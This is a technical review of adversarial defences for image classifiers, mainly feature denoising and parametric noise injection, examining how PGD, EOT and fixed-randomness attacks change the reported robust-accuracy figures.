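The dot-product filter has a simple form. Because $(x_i^{\top}x_j)\,x_j$ equals $x_j x_j^{\top} x_i$, the sum over positions becomes a single matrix:

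$$y_i = M x_i, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} x_j x_j^{\top}$$

The filter multiplies every feature vector in the image by $M$. Take an image with three positions and two channels, where two positions have the features (2, 0) and the third has a stray response, (0, 1). Then

$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 4+4+0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0+0+1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

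and the outputs are (5.33, 0), (5.33, 0) and (0, 0.33). The stray response was half as strong as the others and is now a sixteenth as strong. $M$ amplifies the combinations of channels that are strong across the image as a whole and shrinks those that are weak or rare.

The full block has a milder effect. If $W$ leaves the filtered features unchanged, adding the input back gives (7.33, 0), (7.33, 0) and (0, 1.33), so the stray response is about 18% as strong as the others.

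If the learned convolutions $\theta$ and $\phi$ leave the features unchanged, the Gaussian filter instead returns about (1.94, 0.03) for the first two positions and (0.99, 0.50) for the third. This halves the stray response and gives the third position some of the feature that the other two share.

Neither filter uses any information about which responses come from the attacker. If the attacker produces (1, 0) at the third position instead of (0, 1), the disturbance resembles the common features. The dot-product filter then returns (6, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 0), so the third response is still half as strong as the others.

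Widespread noise causes a worse problem. Suppose a small object produces (2, 0) at one position, and an attack produces (0, 1) at ten others. The dot-product filter returns (0.73, 0) at the object's position and (0, 0.91) at each of the other positions, so the false response is now stronger than the true one. Xie and colleagues' pictures show false activations spread over large regions, so this may matter in practice.

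Real feature maps have hundreds of channels, and training can shape the earlier layers so that their features suit the filter. However, a white-box attacker can compute gradients through $M$ and search for a perturbation that the filter will leave unchanged or amplify.

### Where the blocks sit and how they learn

Xie and colleagues put one denoising block at the end of each of ResNet-152's four main stages, which they call res2 to res5. For a standard 224×224-pixel image, the feature maps have 56×56 positions and 256 channels at the end of res2, but only 7×7 positions and 2,048 channels at the end of res5. Non-local means therefore compares about 9.8 million pairs of positions in the first block and 2,401 in the last. At 7×7, even a local 3×3 patch covers almost a fifth of the image.

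The four matrices $W$ add about 5.6 million weights in total to ResNet-152's roughly 60 million. Extra weights might improve accuracy on their own, so Xie and colleagues also trained networks with null blocks, which have the convolution and the addition but no filter. For black-box tests, they built a larger version with a denoising block after each of the network's 50 residual blocks. To limit the computation, this version compares each position with those in a reduced map, which has a quarter as many positions.

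All of these networks had adversarial training, including the ones without denoising blocks. For each batch of images, the procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class at random for each image. Start PGD from a random point within the budget in 80% of batches, and from the clean image in the other 20%.
2. Take 30 PGD steps towards the chosen class, each of size 1/255, within a budget of 16/255.
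3. Update all the network's weights once, using only the adversarial images (PNI's training also uses the clean ones).

PGD calculates its gradients through the whole network, including the denoising blocks, so the adversarial images also exploit weaknesses in the current blocks. The blocks can then adapt to these images during training.

No term in the loss measures noise in the feature maps. Training adjusts the blocks only to help the network classify adversarial images correctly, and $W$ can help in ways unrelated to removing noise.

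Each batch contained 4,096 images, 32 for each of the 128 graphics processors. Training took 110 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, or about 34,000 weight updates and a million PGD steps. Xie and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%.

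### Cleaning the pixels instead

Liao and colleagues first trained a denoising network to restore the original pixels before the image reached the classifier. For attacks at 16/255 on the classifier they were defending, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy stayed at about 14%. The remaining error grew again as it passed through the classifier.

They then trained the denoiser to make the classifier's outputs match those for the clean image. Accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images did. The denoiser added its own changes, which counteracted the attack.

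Liao and colleagues called these attacks white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" was a better term. The attacks used the classifier's gradients and ignored the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at only 4/255, and every targeted attack succeeded.

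Other defences transformed the image so that PGD had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated several of these by running the transformation normally but calculating the gradient as if it had changed nothing. This works because a transformation meant to preserve an image returns something close to its input. They added EOT when the transformation was also random. Two of the designers of feature denoising, Cihang Xie and Laurens van der Maaten, had each worked on an earlier defence whose accuracy fell to 0% under these attacks.

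Xie and colleagues contrast their blocks with these methods. They point out that the blocks are differentiable, so PGD can attack them directly, but still improve white-box accuracy. However, Liao and colleagues' denoiser was also differentiable, which made it easy to break.

The two methods also differ in training. Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on a fixed set of adversarial images, made in advance by attacking networks that lacked the denoiser, and left the classifier unchanged. Xie and colleagues trained the filters and the classifier together, against new attacks on the whole system. Their better results may therefore come more from adversarial training than from filtering features instead of pixels. A fair comparison would train a pixel denoiser the same way, which Liao and colleagues had suggested as a possible next step.

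## The gains the designers measured under white-box attack

The main test of PNI compared two ResNet-20 networks, both adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, one with noise on its weights and one without. Under PGD-7 at 8/255, Rakin and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 39.1% without PNI and 45.9% with it. Clean accuracy also rose, from 83.8% to 84.9%. An undefended ResNet-20 scores 0.0% under this attack, so adversarial training supplies 39.1 of the 45.9 points and PNI adds 6.8.

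Clean accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, which can explain only a small part of PNI's 6.8-point gain under attack. The other 5.7 points come from a fall in boundary error, from 44.7 to 39.0 percentage points. A weak attack makes boundary error look smaller than it is but doesn't affect clean accuracy, so a stronger attack could remove most of PNI's gain.

### Seven sizes of network

Rakin and colleagues ran the same comparison on deeper networks and on versions of ResNet-20 with 1.5, 2 and 4 times as many channels. "Plain" means adversarial training without PNI. The last column shows the PNI networks' scores with the noise switched off for the test.

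| Network | Clean, plain | Clean, PNI | Robust, plain | Robust, PNI | Robust, PNI with noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 83.8% | 84.9% | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 85.6% | 85.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 86.5% | 86.8% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× width | 85.8% | 86.0% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
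| ResNet-20, 2× width | 86.3% | 86.2% | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, 4× width | 87.5% | 87.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

With the noise on, every network was more accurate under attack. The average gain was 4.7 points, and individual gains ranged from 1.4 points for ResNet-32 to 7.7 for ResNet-44. Clean accuracy rose in five networks and fell in two, for an average gain of 0.1 points. ResNet-20, the main example used by PNI's designers, is the only network whose clean accuracy rose by more than 0.3 points, though they present the method as improving accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

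The published paper adds that PNI helps less as networks grow. The gain does shrink as width increases, from 6.8 points to 4.7 and then to 3.0, but it shows no such trend with depth. ResNet-32 with PNI did worse than the smaller ResNet-20 with PNI, which looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of depth.

The paper gives most results as averages over five trials, with spreads of a few tenths of a point. The trials were meant to account for the randomness in PNI and PGD, and they appear to be repeated tests of the same trained network. If so, the spreads don't show how much the results would vary if the network were trained again.

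Training settings can affect robust accuracy as much as PNI does. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than seven points. Replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by about five points. PNI's published code trains the plain network and the PNI network with the same script, so a difference in settings probably doesn't explain the gain. However, settings that suit one network may not suit the other, and the PNI paper doesn't report tuning them separately.

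PNI has the advantage of adding only 20 parameters to the ordinary ResNet-20. A ResNet-20 four times as wide, without noise, reaches about the same accuracy under white-box attack (46.1%) as the ordinary one with PNI, but it needs 16 times as many parameters.

### Finer noise, rival defences and another attack

*CVPR 2019 PNI*, the page that accompanies He, Rakin and Fan's (2019) code, also lists results for noise with more than one coefficient per layer. With one coefficient per channel, ResNet-20 reached 48.4% accuracy under PGD and 85.2% on clean images, both better than the default version. With one per weight, accuracy under PGD rose to 49.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.7%. The designers' worry about too many coefficients therefore seems justified for one per weight but not for one per channel.

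The published paper reports higher accuracy under attack for PNI than for three other defences that use random noise. The widest ResNet-20 with PNI reaches 49.1%. Adv-BNN, which also combines adversarial training with noise on the weights, reaches 45.4%, random self-ensemble 40% and PixelDP 25%. The four defences run on different networks, so the comparison is loose. More importantly, the same wide ResNet-20 scores 46.1% without PNI, which is already higher than the other three defences.

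The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack has no fixed budget, so robustness is measured by the average size of the changes it needs to fool a network, with size defined as in PixelDP's certificates. In the preprint, Rakin and colleagues reported an average of 1.97 for the widest ResNet-20 both with and without PNI. For ResNet-18, a larger network with 11 million parameters, PNI raised the average from 2.39 to 2.63. The average for undefended versions of both networks was 0.12. The published version gives the same accuracy figures as the preprint but slightly lower C&W averages with PNI, 1.95 for ResNet-20 and 2.62 for ResNet-18.

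PNI made no difference to one network and about a 10% difference to the other. Its designers conclude that it works better in networks with more spare capacity. But in their PGD tests the gain shrank as ResNet-20 became wider, which suggests the opposite, and two networks are too few to settle the question. The attack also took only ten gradient steps at each stage of its search, so smaller successful changes may well exist for both networks.

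On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gain almost disappears. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, Rakin and colleagues measured 94.75% accuracy with plain adversarial training and 94.99% with PNI. They attribute the small difference to the small network and the simple images, on which adversarial training already does well.

### Switching the noise off

PNI could make a network more robust by leading training to better weights, or by adding noise while the network is under attack. Rakin and colleagues tested this by removing the noise from networks trained with PNI and attacking them again.

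Removing the noise after training cut ResNet-20's robust accuracy from 45.9% to about 31.5% (the paper gives 31.45% in one table and 31.6% in another). That is more than seven points below the 39.1% of plain adversarial training, which uses no noise. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 85.5%. The other five versions also fell below 39.1% robust accuracy without their noise: 34.9% for noise on the input pixels, 33.5% to 33.9% for noise on the activations, and 33.2% to 33.3% for noise on weights and activations together.

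In ResNet-20, the weights of the PNI network resist attack less well than those of the plain network when the noise is turned off. This is hard to reconcile with the view of PNI as a regulariser, because if it worked as dropout does, its weights should resist attack better even without the noise. The noise present during the test is worth about 14 points in all, but some of that only makes up for the weaker weights.

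Noise could produce those 14 points in two ways. It may merely obfuscate the gradients, in which case a better attack will break the defence. Or it may offer real protection, because a network's output changes more smoothly with the image when it is averaged over many random draws, which is the principle behind PixelDP's certificates. There would then be fewer adversarial examples within the budget. Removing the noise removes both effects, so this test can't separate them. An attack that uses EOT would be more informative, and other teams later ran such attacks.

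Alternatively, the weights may be less weak than they appear when tested without the noise, because training fitted them to work with it. But removing the noise didn't reduce clean accuracy, so any mismatch would have to affect only attacked images. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument.

With the noise off, ResNet-56 was the only one of the seven networks to score higher than it did with plain adversarial training. It scored 41.6%, compared with 40.1%, so about a quarter of PNI's 6.2-point gain remained. Its weights seem to have improved, as the regularisation account predicts. The other six networks scored between one and eight points lower than with plain adversarial training. The shortfall was generally smaller in the larger networks, so ResNet-56 may belong to a trend, but a 1.5-point margin from one training run is weak evidence.

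Rakin and colleagues concluded that the improvement did not come from weakening the attack. They relied mainly on Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs of gradient obfuscation, and on PGD with more steps. In the supplement, they show that PNI narrows the spread of the weights in ResNet-20's first layer, which they take as a sign of regularisation. The narrower spread shows that PNI altered training, but not that the altered weights are more robust. On ResNet-20, the test without noise suggests that they are less robust.

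### Where the ImageNet headline comes from

Feature denoising's main result on ImageNet was 55.7% accuracy, 27.8 points above an earlier 27.9%. The denoising blocks account for only 3.2 of those points. A ResNet-101 that Xie and colleagues trained without the blocks scored 49.7%, which accounts for 21.8 points, and moving to the deeper ResNet-152 added the other 2.8.

The 27.9% figure comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logit pairing is adversarial training with an extra loss term that encourages the network to give similar class scores to a clean image and its adversarial copy. Kannan and colleagues used a different network, Inception-v3, and attacks of at most ten steps. Their adversarial training without logit pairing reached only 3.9%, so two teams that both trained on PGD examples got 3.9% and 52.5% at the same budget.

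In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) later investigated why the two systems differed. They trained a ResNet-101 with logit pairing, using settings close to the original ones, and measured 38.1% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 2.1% under 2,000 steps. They then changed the settings one by one. The optimiser, learning rate and number of processors made little difference, but increasing the number of PGD steps during training from 10 to 30 raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%.

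The earlier result was in doubt even before feature denoising appeared. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used up to 1,000 PGD steps to attack the model that Kannan and colleagues had released, and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the finding but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Xie and colleagues mention the controversy. A lower starting point would make their overall improvement larger, but the extra would come entirely from their adversarial training, because the gain from denoising is measured against their own plain ResNet-152.

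### What the blocks add

Xie and colleagues also tried FGSM and two multi-step versions of it, but found PGD stronger. They then ran PGD for up to 2,000 steps, far more than anyone had reported on ImageNet. At 2,000 steps, accuracy fell to 39.2% for the plain ResNet-152 and 42.6% for the one with denoising blocks, a difference of 3.4 points. Accuracy was levelling off, so more steps of the same attack would probably have changed little.

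The 2,000-step result deserves more weight than the 10-step headline figure. Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images, and it scored 56.2% under PGD-10, slightly above the denoising network's 55.7%. Under 2,000 steps it dropped to 20.9%. A 10-step attack at this budget can therefore make a fragile network look state of the art. The denoising network held up under the 2,000-step attack, and its lead over the plain network didn't shrink.

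PNI also trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and its main results come from attacks of only seven steps. The same collapse may not happen with PNI, though. Xie and Yuille found that it didn't occur on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, and they cite earlier work in which models given mixed training stayed robust on CIFAR-10.

Adding the blocks also raised the adversarially trained ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 62.3% to 65.3%, a gain almost as large as the one under attack. Boundary error therefore barely changed, falling from 9.8 to 9.6 percentage points under PGD-10 and from 23.1 to 22.7 under 2,000 steps. The blocks seem to have made the network better at classifying images in general, while the attack still overturned nearly the same number of correct answers.

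The pattern is the reverse of PNI's. This makes the improvement more believable, since a weakness in the attack can't inflate clean accuracy. But it fits less well with the idea that the blocks work by removing the attacker's noise, because removing noise should mainly help on attacked images. That idea could still be right if the blocks let the network cope with adversarial images while losing less accuracy on clean ones, and the two accuracy figures can't rule this out.

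Changes unrelated to filtering have produced gains of similar size. Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets, rescales features using statistics from the current batch during training and stored statistics afterwards. Xie and Yuille switched to the stored statistics for the last ten passes through the training data, without adding denoising blocks. Accuracy under a 2,000-step attack rose from 39.2% to 42.2%, nearly the 42.6% that the blocks had achieved, with no extra computation. Halving the batch size as well raised it to 43.3%. Unlike the blocks, the switch to stored statistics didn't improve accuracy under PGD-10 or on clean images. The gains from the two methods might add up, but Xie and Yuille didn't test them together.

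### Is it the filter?

To see whether extra parameters alone could explain the gain, Xie and colleagues trained one ResNet-152 with four null blocks and another with four extra standard residual blocks, which make it a ResNet-164. They plotted accuracy under attacks of 10 to 100 steps. The extra standard blocks helped somewhat, but every kind of filter, including the simple 3×3 mean, did better than the standard blocks, the null blocks and the plain network.

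The null block matches the dot-product, mean and median versions in its number of parameters, but it is a weaker control than it appears. Without the filter, the block computes

$$z_i = x_i + W x_i = (I + W)\,x_i$$

which is a single matrix applied at every position. The layers that follow begin with matrix multiplications of their own and could do the same job, so a null block adds parameters without letting the network compute anything new. The standard blocks are a better control because they contain nonlinear steps and a 3×3 convolution, which combines neighbouring positions. They cannot combine distant ones, however, as non-local means does. Some of the advantage of non-local means might therefore come from access to the whole image rather than from denoising. The local filters also beat the standard blocks, and this explanation doesn't cover them.

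Removing the 1×1 convolution from the non-local version of the denoising block lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% under PGD-10 and from 45.5% to 36.8% under 100 steps. Xie and Yuille list 41.7% for the plain ResNet-152 under 100 steps, so a block that only added the filtered features to its input was about five points worse than no block. When the block did not add its input back to the filtered features, the training loss never came down.

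Xie and colleagues conclude that denoising is not sufficient and that the network has to combine filtered and original features properly. The result supports the stronger claim that the filter was harmful unless the network could learn how to use its output. The learned matrix $W$ can amplify some channels, ignore others, or subtract the filtered features. In Tao and colleagues' networks, it mostly subtracted them. The filters clearly supply something that null blocks lack, but these experiments don't establish that removing noise is what helps.

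More blocks didn't obviously help against white-box attacks either. For a 2018 competition, the team used a ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block. It scored 56.0% under PGD-10 and 40.4% under 100 steps, lower than the 45.5% that the ResNet-152 with four blocks scored. The two systems also differed in training settings, so the number of blocks may not explain the lower score.

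With ordinary training, every version with added blocks came within 0.2 points of the plain ResNet-152's clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the blocks deal with noise that only adversarial images produce.

Another possible reason is that ordinary training did not benefit from a more capable network. In the same setting, adding blocks to the smaller ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points, although there were no adversarial images. Xie and Yuille saw a similar contrast when they made networks deeper. Going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points after adversarial training, but clean accuracy by only 0.5 points after ordinary training. They suggest that even ResNet-152 is too small for adversarial training. If so, almost any useful addition might help adversarial training but not ordinary training. The best evidence against network size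 as the full explanation is that the filters helped more than the extra standard blocks did.

Xie and colleagues repeated the ordinary training of the plain ResNet-152 twice, and the three runs differed by less than 0.1 points. They report no repeats of adversarial training, so the chance variation in the 3.2-point gain is unknown. The results for different filters partly make up for this, since each filter required its own training run and every filter beat every control. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain small differences between filters.

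### Random targets

All of these ImageNet figures come from attacks with random targets, a practice Xie and colleagues adopted from Kannan and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues objected that the reasons for using targeted attacks on ImageNet don't apply when the aim is to show that a defence is secure.

The choice of attack greatly affects the results. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) compares three defences on ImageNet, including feature denoising, and reports that an untargeted attack at 16/255 left all three below 8% accuracy.

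## Later white-box tests

Rakin and colleagues denied that PNI works by weakening the attack, mainly because PNI showed none of the five warning signs of gradient obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues had listed, and because it kept its lead when PGD took 100 steps. Both results are still possible if the noise weakens the attack without disabling it.

### Five warning signs

Each sign is a result that shouldn't occur if an attack is working properly.

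| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Rakin and colleagues' evidence on PNI |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones | Extra steps should help, so the longer attack has probably got stuck | FGSM left ResNet-20 with 54.5% accuracy, PGD-7 with 45.9% |
| Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | Black-box attacks did less damage |
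| Attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail | With no limit, an attacker can turn the image into anything | Accuracy on ResNet-18 fell to 0% as the budget grew |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Even 100,000 random guesses shouldn't beat a working gradient | PGD could already break the network at larger budgets, so they considered the sign absent |
| A larger budget doesn't increase success | A larger budget includes every smaller one | Success rose with the budget |

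The argument about random sampling is the weakest of these. The sign concerns images that survive PGD at a given budget, and PGD's success at a larger budget does not show whether random guesses would break those images at the original budget.

More generally, the signs detect badly broken gradients, whereas PNI's gradients are only noisy. A noisy gradient still points in roughly the right direction on average, so a ten-step attack works better than a one-step attack, and a larger budget helps. With an unlimited budget, even a poorly aimed change can ruin the image. A defence can therefore show none of the five signs and still get much of its measured robustness from noise in the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

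Many researchers nevertheless came to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that used it this way, including those on PNI, Learn2Perturb and weight-covariance alignment.

### More steps or more draws

Rakin and colleagues' second argument was that if PNI worked by giving PGD a wrong gradient from a single noise draw, enough steps should break it. They attacked a ResNet-18 with up to 100 steps. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps, both with PNI and with plain adversarial training, and remained higher with PNI. They concluded that even if PNI obfuscates gradients to some extent, this isn't the main source of its robustness.

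The trouble with this argument is that PGD uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the gradient averaged over all possible noise is 0.2, and that a single draw adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $k$ draws divides the error by $\sqrt{k}$, so the probability of getting the right sign is

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\big(0.2\sqrt{k}\big)$$

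where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. One draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, 25 draws give it 84% of the time and 100 draws 98% of the time.

With one draw per step, the pixel value moves the right way on 58% of steps and the wrong way on 42%, always by a full step. Over many steps the errors would cancel out if the value could move freely, but the budget stops it at the edge of the permitted range. Once it is there, further steps in the right direction have no effect, while steps in the wrong direction still move it back.

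Suppose the budget is three steps wide on each side of the original value. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* uses roughly this ratio for PGD, with a step of 0.01 and a budget of 0.031. If the average gradient stays the same, the value settles into a random walk in which each position is about 1.4 times as likely as its neighbour on the less damaging side. On average, it is 39% of the way from the original value to the damaging edge. It reaches this state within about 40 steps, and thousands more would not bring the average closer to the edge. With 25 draws per step the average is 92% of the way, and with 100 draws it is 99%.

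A long attack can therefore stop improving well short of the worst perturbation. Attacks on a model with plain adversarial training also stopped improving at about 40 steps, but that model's gradients contain no noise, so a plateau can have a different cause.

More steps can replace averaging if they are also smaller. With steps a tenth as large, the value would settle about 91% of the way to the edge, because many draws would influence it before it crossed the range. Getting there from the original image would take about 200 steps. Lengthening the attack without shrinking the steps mostly wastes the extra computation.

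Real gradients differ from pixel to pixel. Where the average gradient is large compared with the noise, one draw is enough. Averaging several draws helps with the many pixels whose gradients are small, and these matter because an attack adds up thousands of small effects.

### PNI under averaged gradients

Popovic and colleagues ran the missing test. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with PNI in every convolutional layer, and compared it with the same network without PNI. For DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, they started from a pretrained network, added PNI to only one set of weights in each block, and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on all 1,000 classes.

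All the attacks were untargeted, and each started from five random points so that the strongest attempt could be used. For the averaged attacks, they used EOT with 25 draws per step on ResNet-50 and five on DeiT-S. At a budget of 4/255, the results were:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD-10 | PGD-10 with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no PNI | 78.1% | 61.7% | – | 50.9% | – |
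| PNI-W, one α per layer | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| PNI-W, one α per channel | 82.5% | 72.7% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| PNI-W, one α per weight | 79.8% | 72.4% | 62.9% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| PNI-A, one α per layer | 82.1% | 67.3% | 56.9% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| PNI-A, one α per channel | 81.9% | 67.9% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 43.3% |
| DeiT-S, no PNI | 65.0% | 40.0% | – | 27.2% | – |
| PNI-W, one α per layer | 68.8% | 47.1% | 41.6% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

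Under ordinary PGD-10, the default version of PNI seemed to raise robust accuracy by 9.7 points on ResNet-50 and 3.8 points on DeiT-S. When the attack averaged the gradient, PNI instead lowered accuracy by 6.4 and 1.3 points. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in every comparison they made, which covered five versions of PNI on ResNet-50 and three on DeiT-S, each at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At the smaller budget, default PNI on ResNet-50 raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 65.4% to 70.3%, but accuracy fell to 62.7% when the attack averaged the gradient.

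"Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security" concluded that parametric noise injection (PNI) improves robustness mostly through gradient obfuscation. It recommended adding expectation over transformation (EOT) to the checklist used to detect gradient obfuscation, but cautioned that the expanded checklist might still miss some cases.

PNI did improve clean accuracy, by 3.9 points on ResNet-50 and 3.7 on DeiT-S. Boundary error on ResNet-50 therefore rose by more than robust accuracy fell, from 27.2 to 37.5 percentage points. These results would be expected if the noise had weakened the attack during training as well as during the test. The network would then have learned from easier adversarial examples and ended up closer to an ordinarily trained one, with better clean accuracy and less robustness. The designers' own test on ResNet-20 fits this explanation, since the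 network trained with PNI was less robust to PGD than the plain network when the noise was switched off.

Another possible explanation is the training loss. PNI's original recipe gives clean images half the weight in the loss, which by itself tends to favour clean accuracy. Popovic and colleagues don't say whether they kept that loss for PNI or whether they trained the plain network with the same one.

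### How far the result carries

The experiment differs from the original in almost every setting. Popovic and colleagues used larger networks and images, smaller budgets and a fast form of adversarial training that takes one gradient step per update. Their results show that PNI can fail badly while appearing to work, but they don't establish how much of the original 6.8-point gain on ResNet-20 would remain.

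The attacks were also short, with ten steps from each of five starting points. The averaged attack used 25 draws per step, so it computed 1,250 gradients for each image, while the attack on the plain ResNet-50 computed only 50. The plain model's 50.9% would probably fall under a longer attack, which would narrow the gap.

It is unlikely to fall by 6.4 points, though. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy of 49.1% under PGD-20 and 47.5% under PGD-100 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points with five times as many steps, but on a different network and at a larger budget.

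Restarts can't explain the reversal, because PNI came out ahead in the attacks without averaging, which used the same number of restarts. They can still put a randomised network at a disadvantage. If an image counts as lost whenever any of the five attempts succeeds, the network has five chances to make a mistake because of an unlucky noise draw.

Some of the one-step results with EOT favour PNI. On DeiT-S, all six PNI networks were more accurate than the plain network under averaged FGSM, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. On ResNet-50, one of ten was, the version with a coefficient for each weight at 4/255. These gains are small compared with DeiT-S's gain on clean images, and they disappeared when the attack took ten steps. The ten-step results are the better guide because accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the ten-step attack gives a tighter bound.

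DeiT-S lost much less from PNI than ResNet-50 did, but it had noise in fewer layers, and the attack on it averaged five draws instead of 25. Either could account for the difference, so these results don't show that PNI suits transformers better.

### Which random perturbations help

Two years earlier, Adam Dziedzic and Sanjay Krishnan had compared PNI with other noisy defences in *Analysis of Random Perturbations*. They started with six ways of altering an image before classification. Three compress the image by discarding high frequencies, reducing the number of colours or simplifying its matrix of pixels, and three add Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise.

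When the attacker ignored the defence and made the smallest change that would fool the classifier, all six defences restored accuracy from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, provided they altered the image by a suitable amount. The size of the defence's alteration mattered much more than the type of noise.

Dziedzic and Krishnan attributed this success to the kind of attack used. An attack that minimises its change to the image stops just past the decision boundary, where a small random change can move the image back across it. They measured how sharply the network's output curves around each image, and the largest curvatures were about ten times as high for adversarial images as for clean ones. An attacker can keep the image from crossing back by moving it further past the boundary, with a change that is still too small to see.

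Attacks also carry over between the six defences because the defences are similar. Dziedzic and Krishnan built adversarial examples against one defence and tested them on the rest, starting from an undefended accuracy of 93.6%. Examples built against Laplace noise reduced accuracy to 3% with frequency compression, to between 23% and 25% with colour reduction, matrix simplification and Gaussian noise, and to 39% with uniform noise. Accuracy with Laplace noise itself remained higher, at 47%, even though the examples were built against it. The attacker had allowed for only one noise draw, and allowing for many could reduce accuracy to 0%.

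Attacks built against frequency compression worked poorly against the other five defences, with accuracy staying at 78% or higher for each. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use should therefore prepare for strong noise.

Noise inside the network worked better, but only if the network was trained with it. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights of an ordinarily trained VGG-16 reduced its accuracy to chance, while a VGG-16 trained with noise tolerated 0.07. Noise on feature maps worked better when added before every convolutional layer than when added only at the input or only in deeper layers.

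Dziedzic and Krishnan found feature-map noise much more effective than weight noise, while PNI's designers had found weight noise slightly better. Dziedzic and Krishnan's explanation is that a network has about ten times as many feature values as weights, and the feature values vary about ten times as much, which leaves room for more noise. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because PNI's designers learned the strength of all their noise and used adversarial training throughout, whereas Dziedzic and Krishnan's comparison used fixed noise without adversarial training.

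They then tested PNI itself on ResNet-20, the network PNI's designers had used most, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. Their attacks took account of the randomness, and PGD ran for up to 1,000 steps. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, PNI-W matched plain adversarial training at most perturbation sizes and was slightly better only at large ones. Popovic and colleagues' finding that PNI does harm may therefore not apply to the original setting, but this test does not show much benefit there either.

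Hand-tuned noise on the feature maps, which beat PNI-W in most of these tests, may also get some of its measured robustness from noisy gradients. When Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked random self-ensemble, which relies on that kind of noise, averaging ten draws lowered its accuracy about 10 points further than ordinary PGD did. Additional draws had progressively less effect.

### Does averaging go far enough?

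Popovic and colleagues treated EOT as the test that exposes a random defence, but Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that even EOT can make a defence look stronger than it is. They studied diffusion-based purification, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, often adding more randomness during removal. A separate classifier labels the result.

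On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one such system had a clean accuracy of about 86%. PGD reduced it to 71.9%, and PGD with EOT reduced it to 59.3%. Liu and Wei then fixed the random numbers so that the attack and the test used the same draw, and ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 59.0% under an averaged attack and 29.5% with the randomness fixed.

Their explanation is that EOT amounts to a transfer attack. It finds a perturbation that works against the average of many noisy systems, but the test uses a single system with its own noise draw. They measured how closely the EOT perturbations matched the ones PGD found for the actual draw, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.17, compared with 0.08 for perturbations made for two different draws, so averaging over draws helped only a little.

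A geometric model shows why direction matters so much. For a fixed draw, suppose there is one especially damaging direction $u$ of unit length, and that a perturbation $\delta$ fools the system if it goes far enough that way:

$$u^{\top}\delta > \gamma$$

If $\delta$ has length $r$ and its similarity to $u$ is $\rho$, the left-hand side equals $r\rho$. A perturbation with a similarity of 0.17 must be about six times as long as one in the direction of $u$ to have the same effect. In a separate classifier without randomness, Liu and Wei gradually rotated perturbations from random directions towards the damaging one. Accuracy usually dropped abruptly, as the model predicts.

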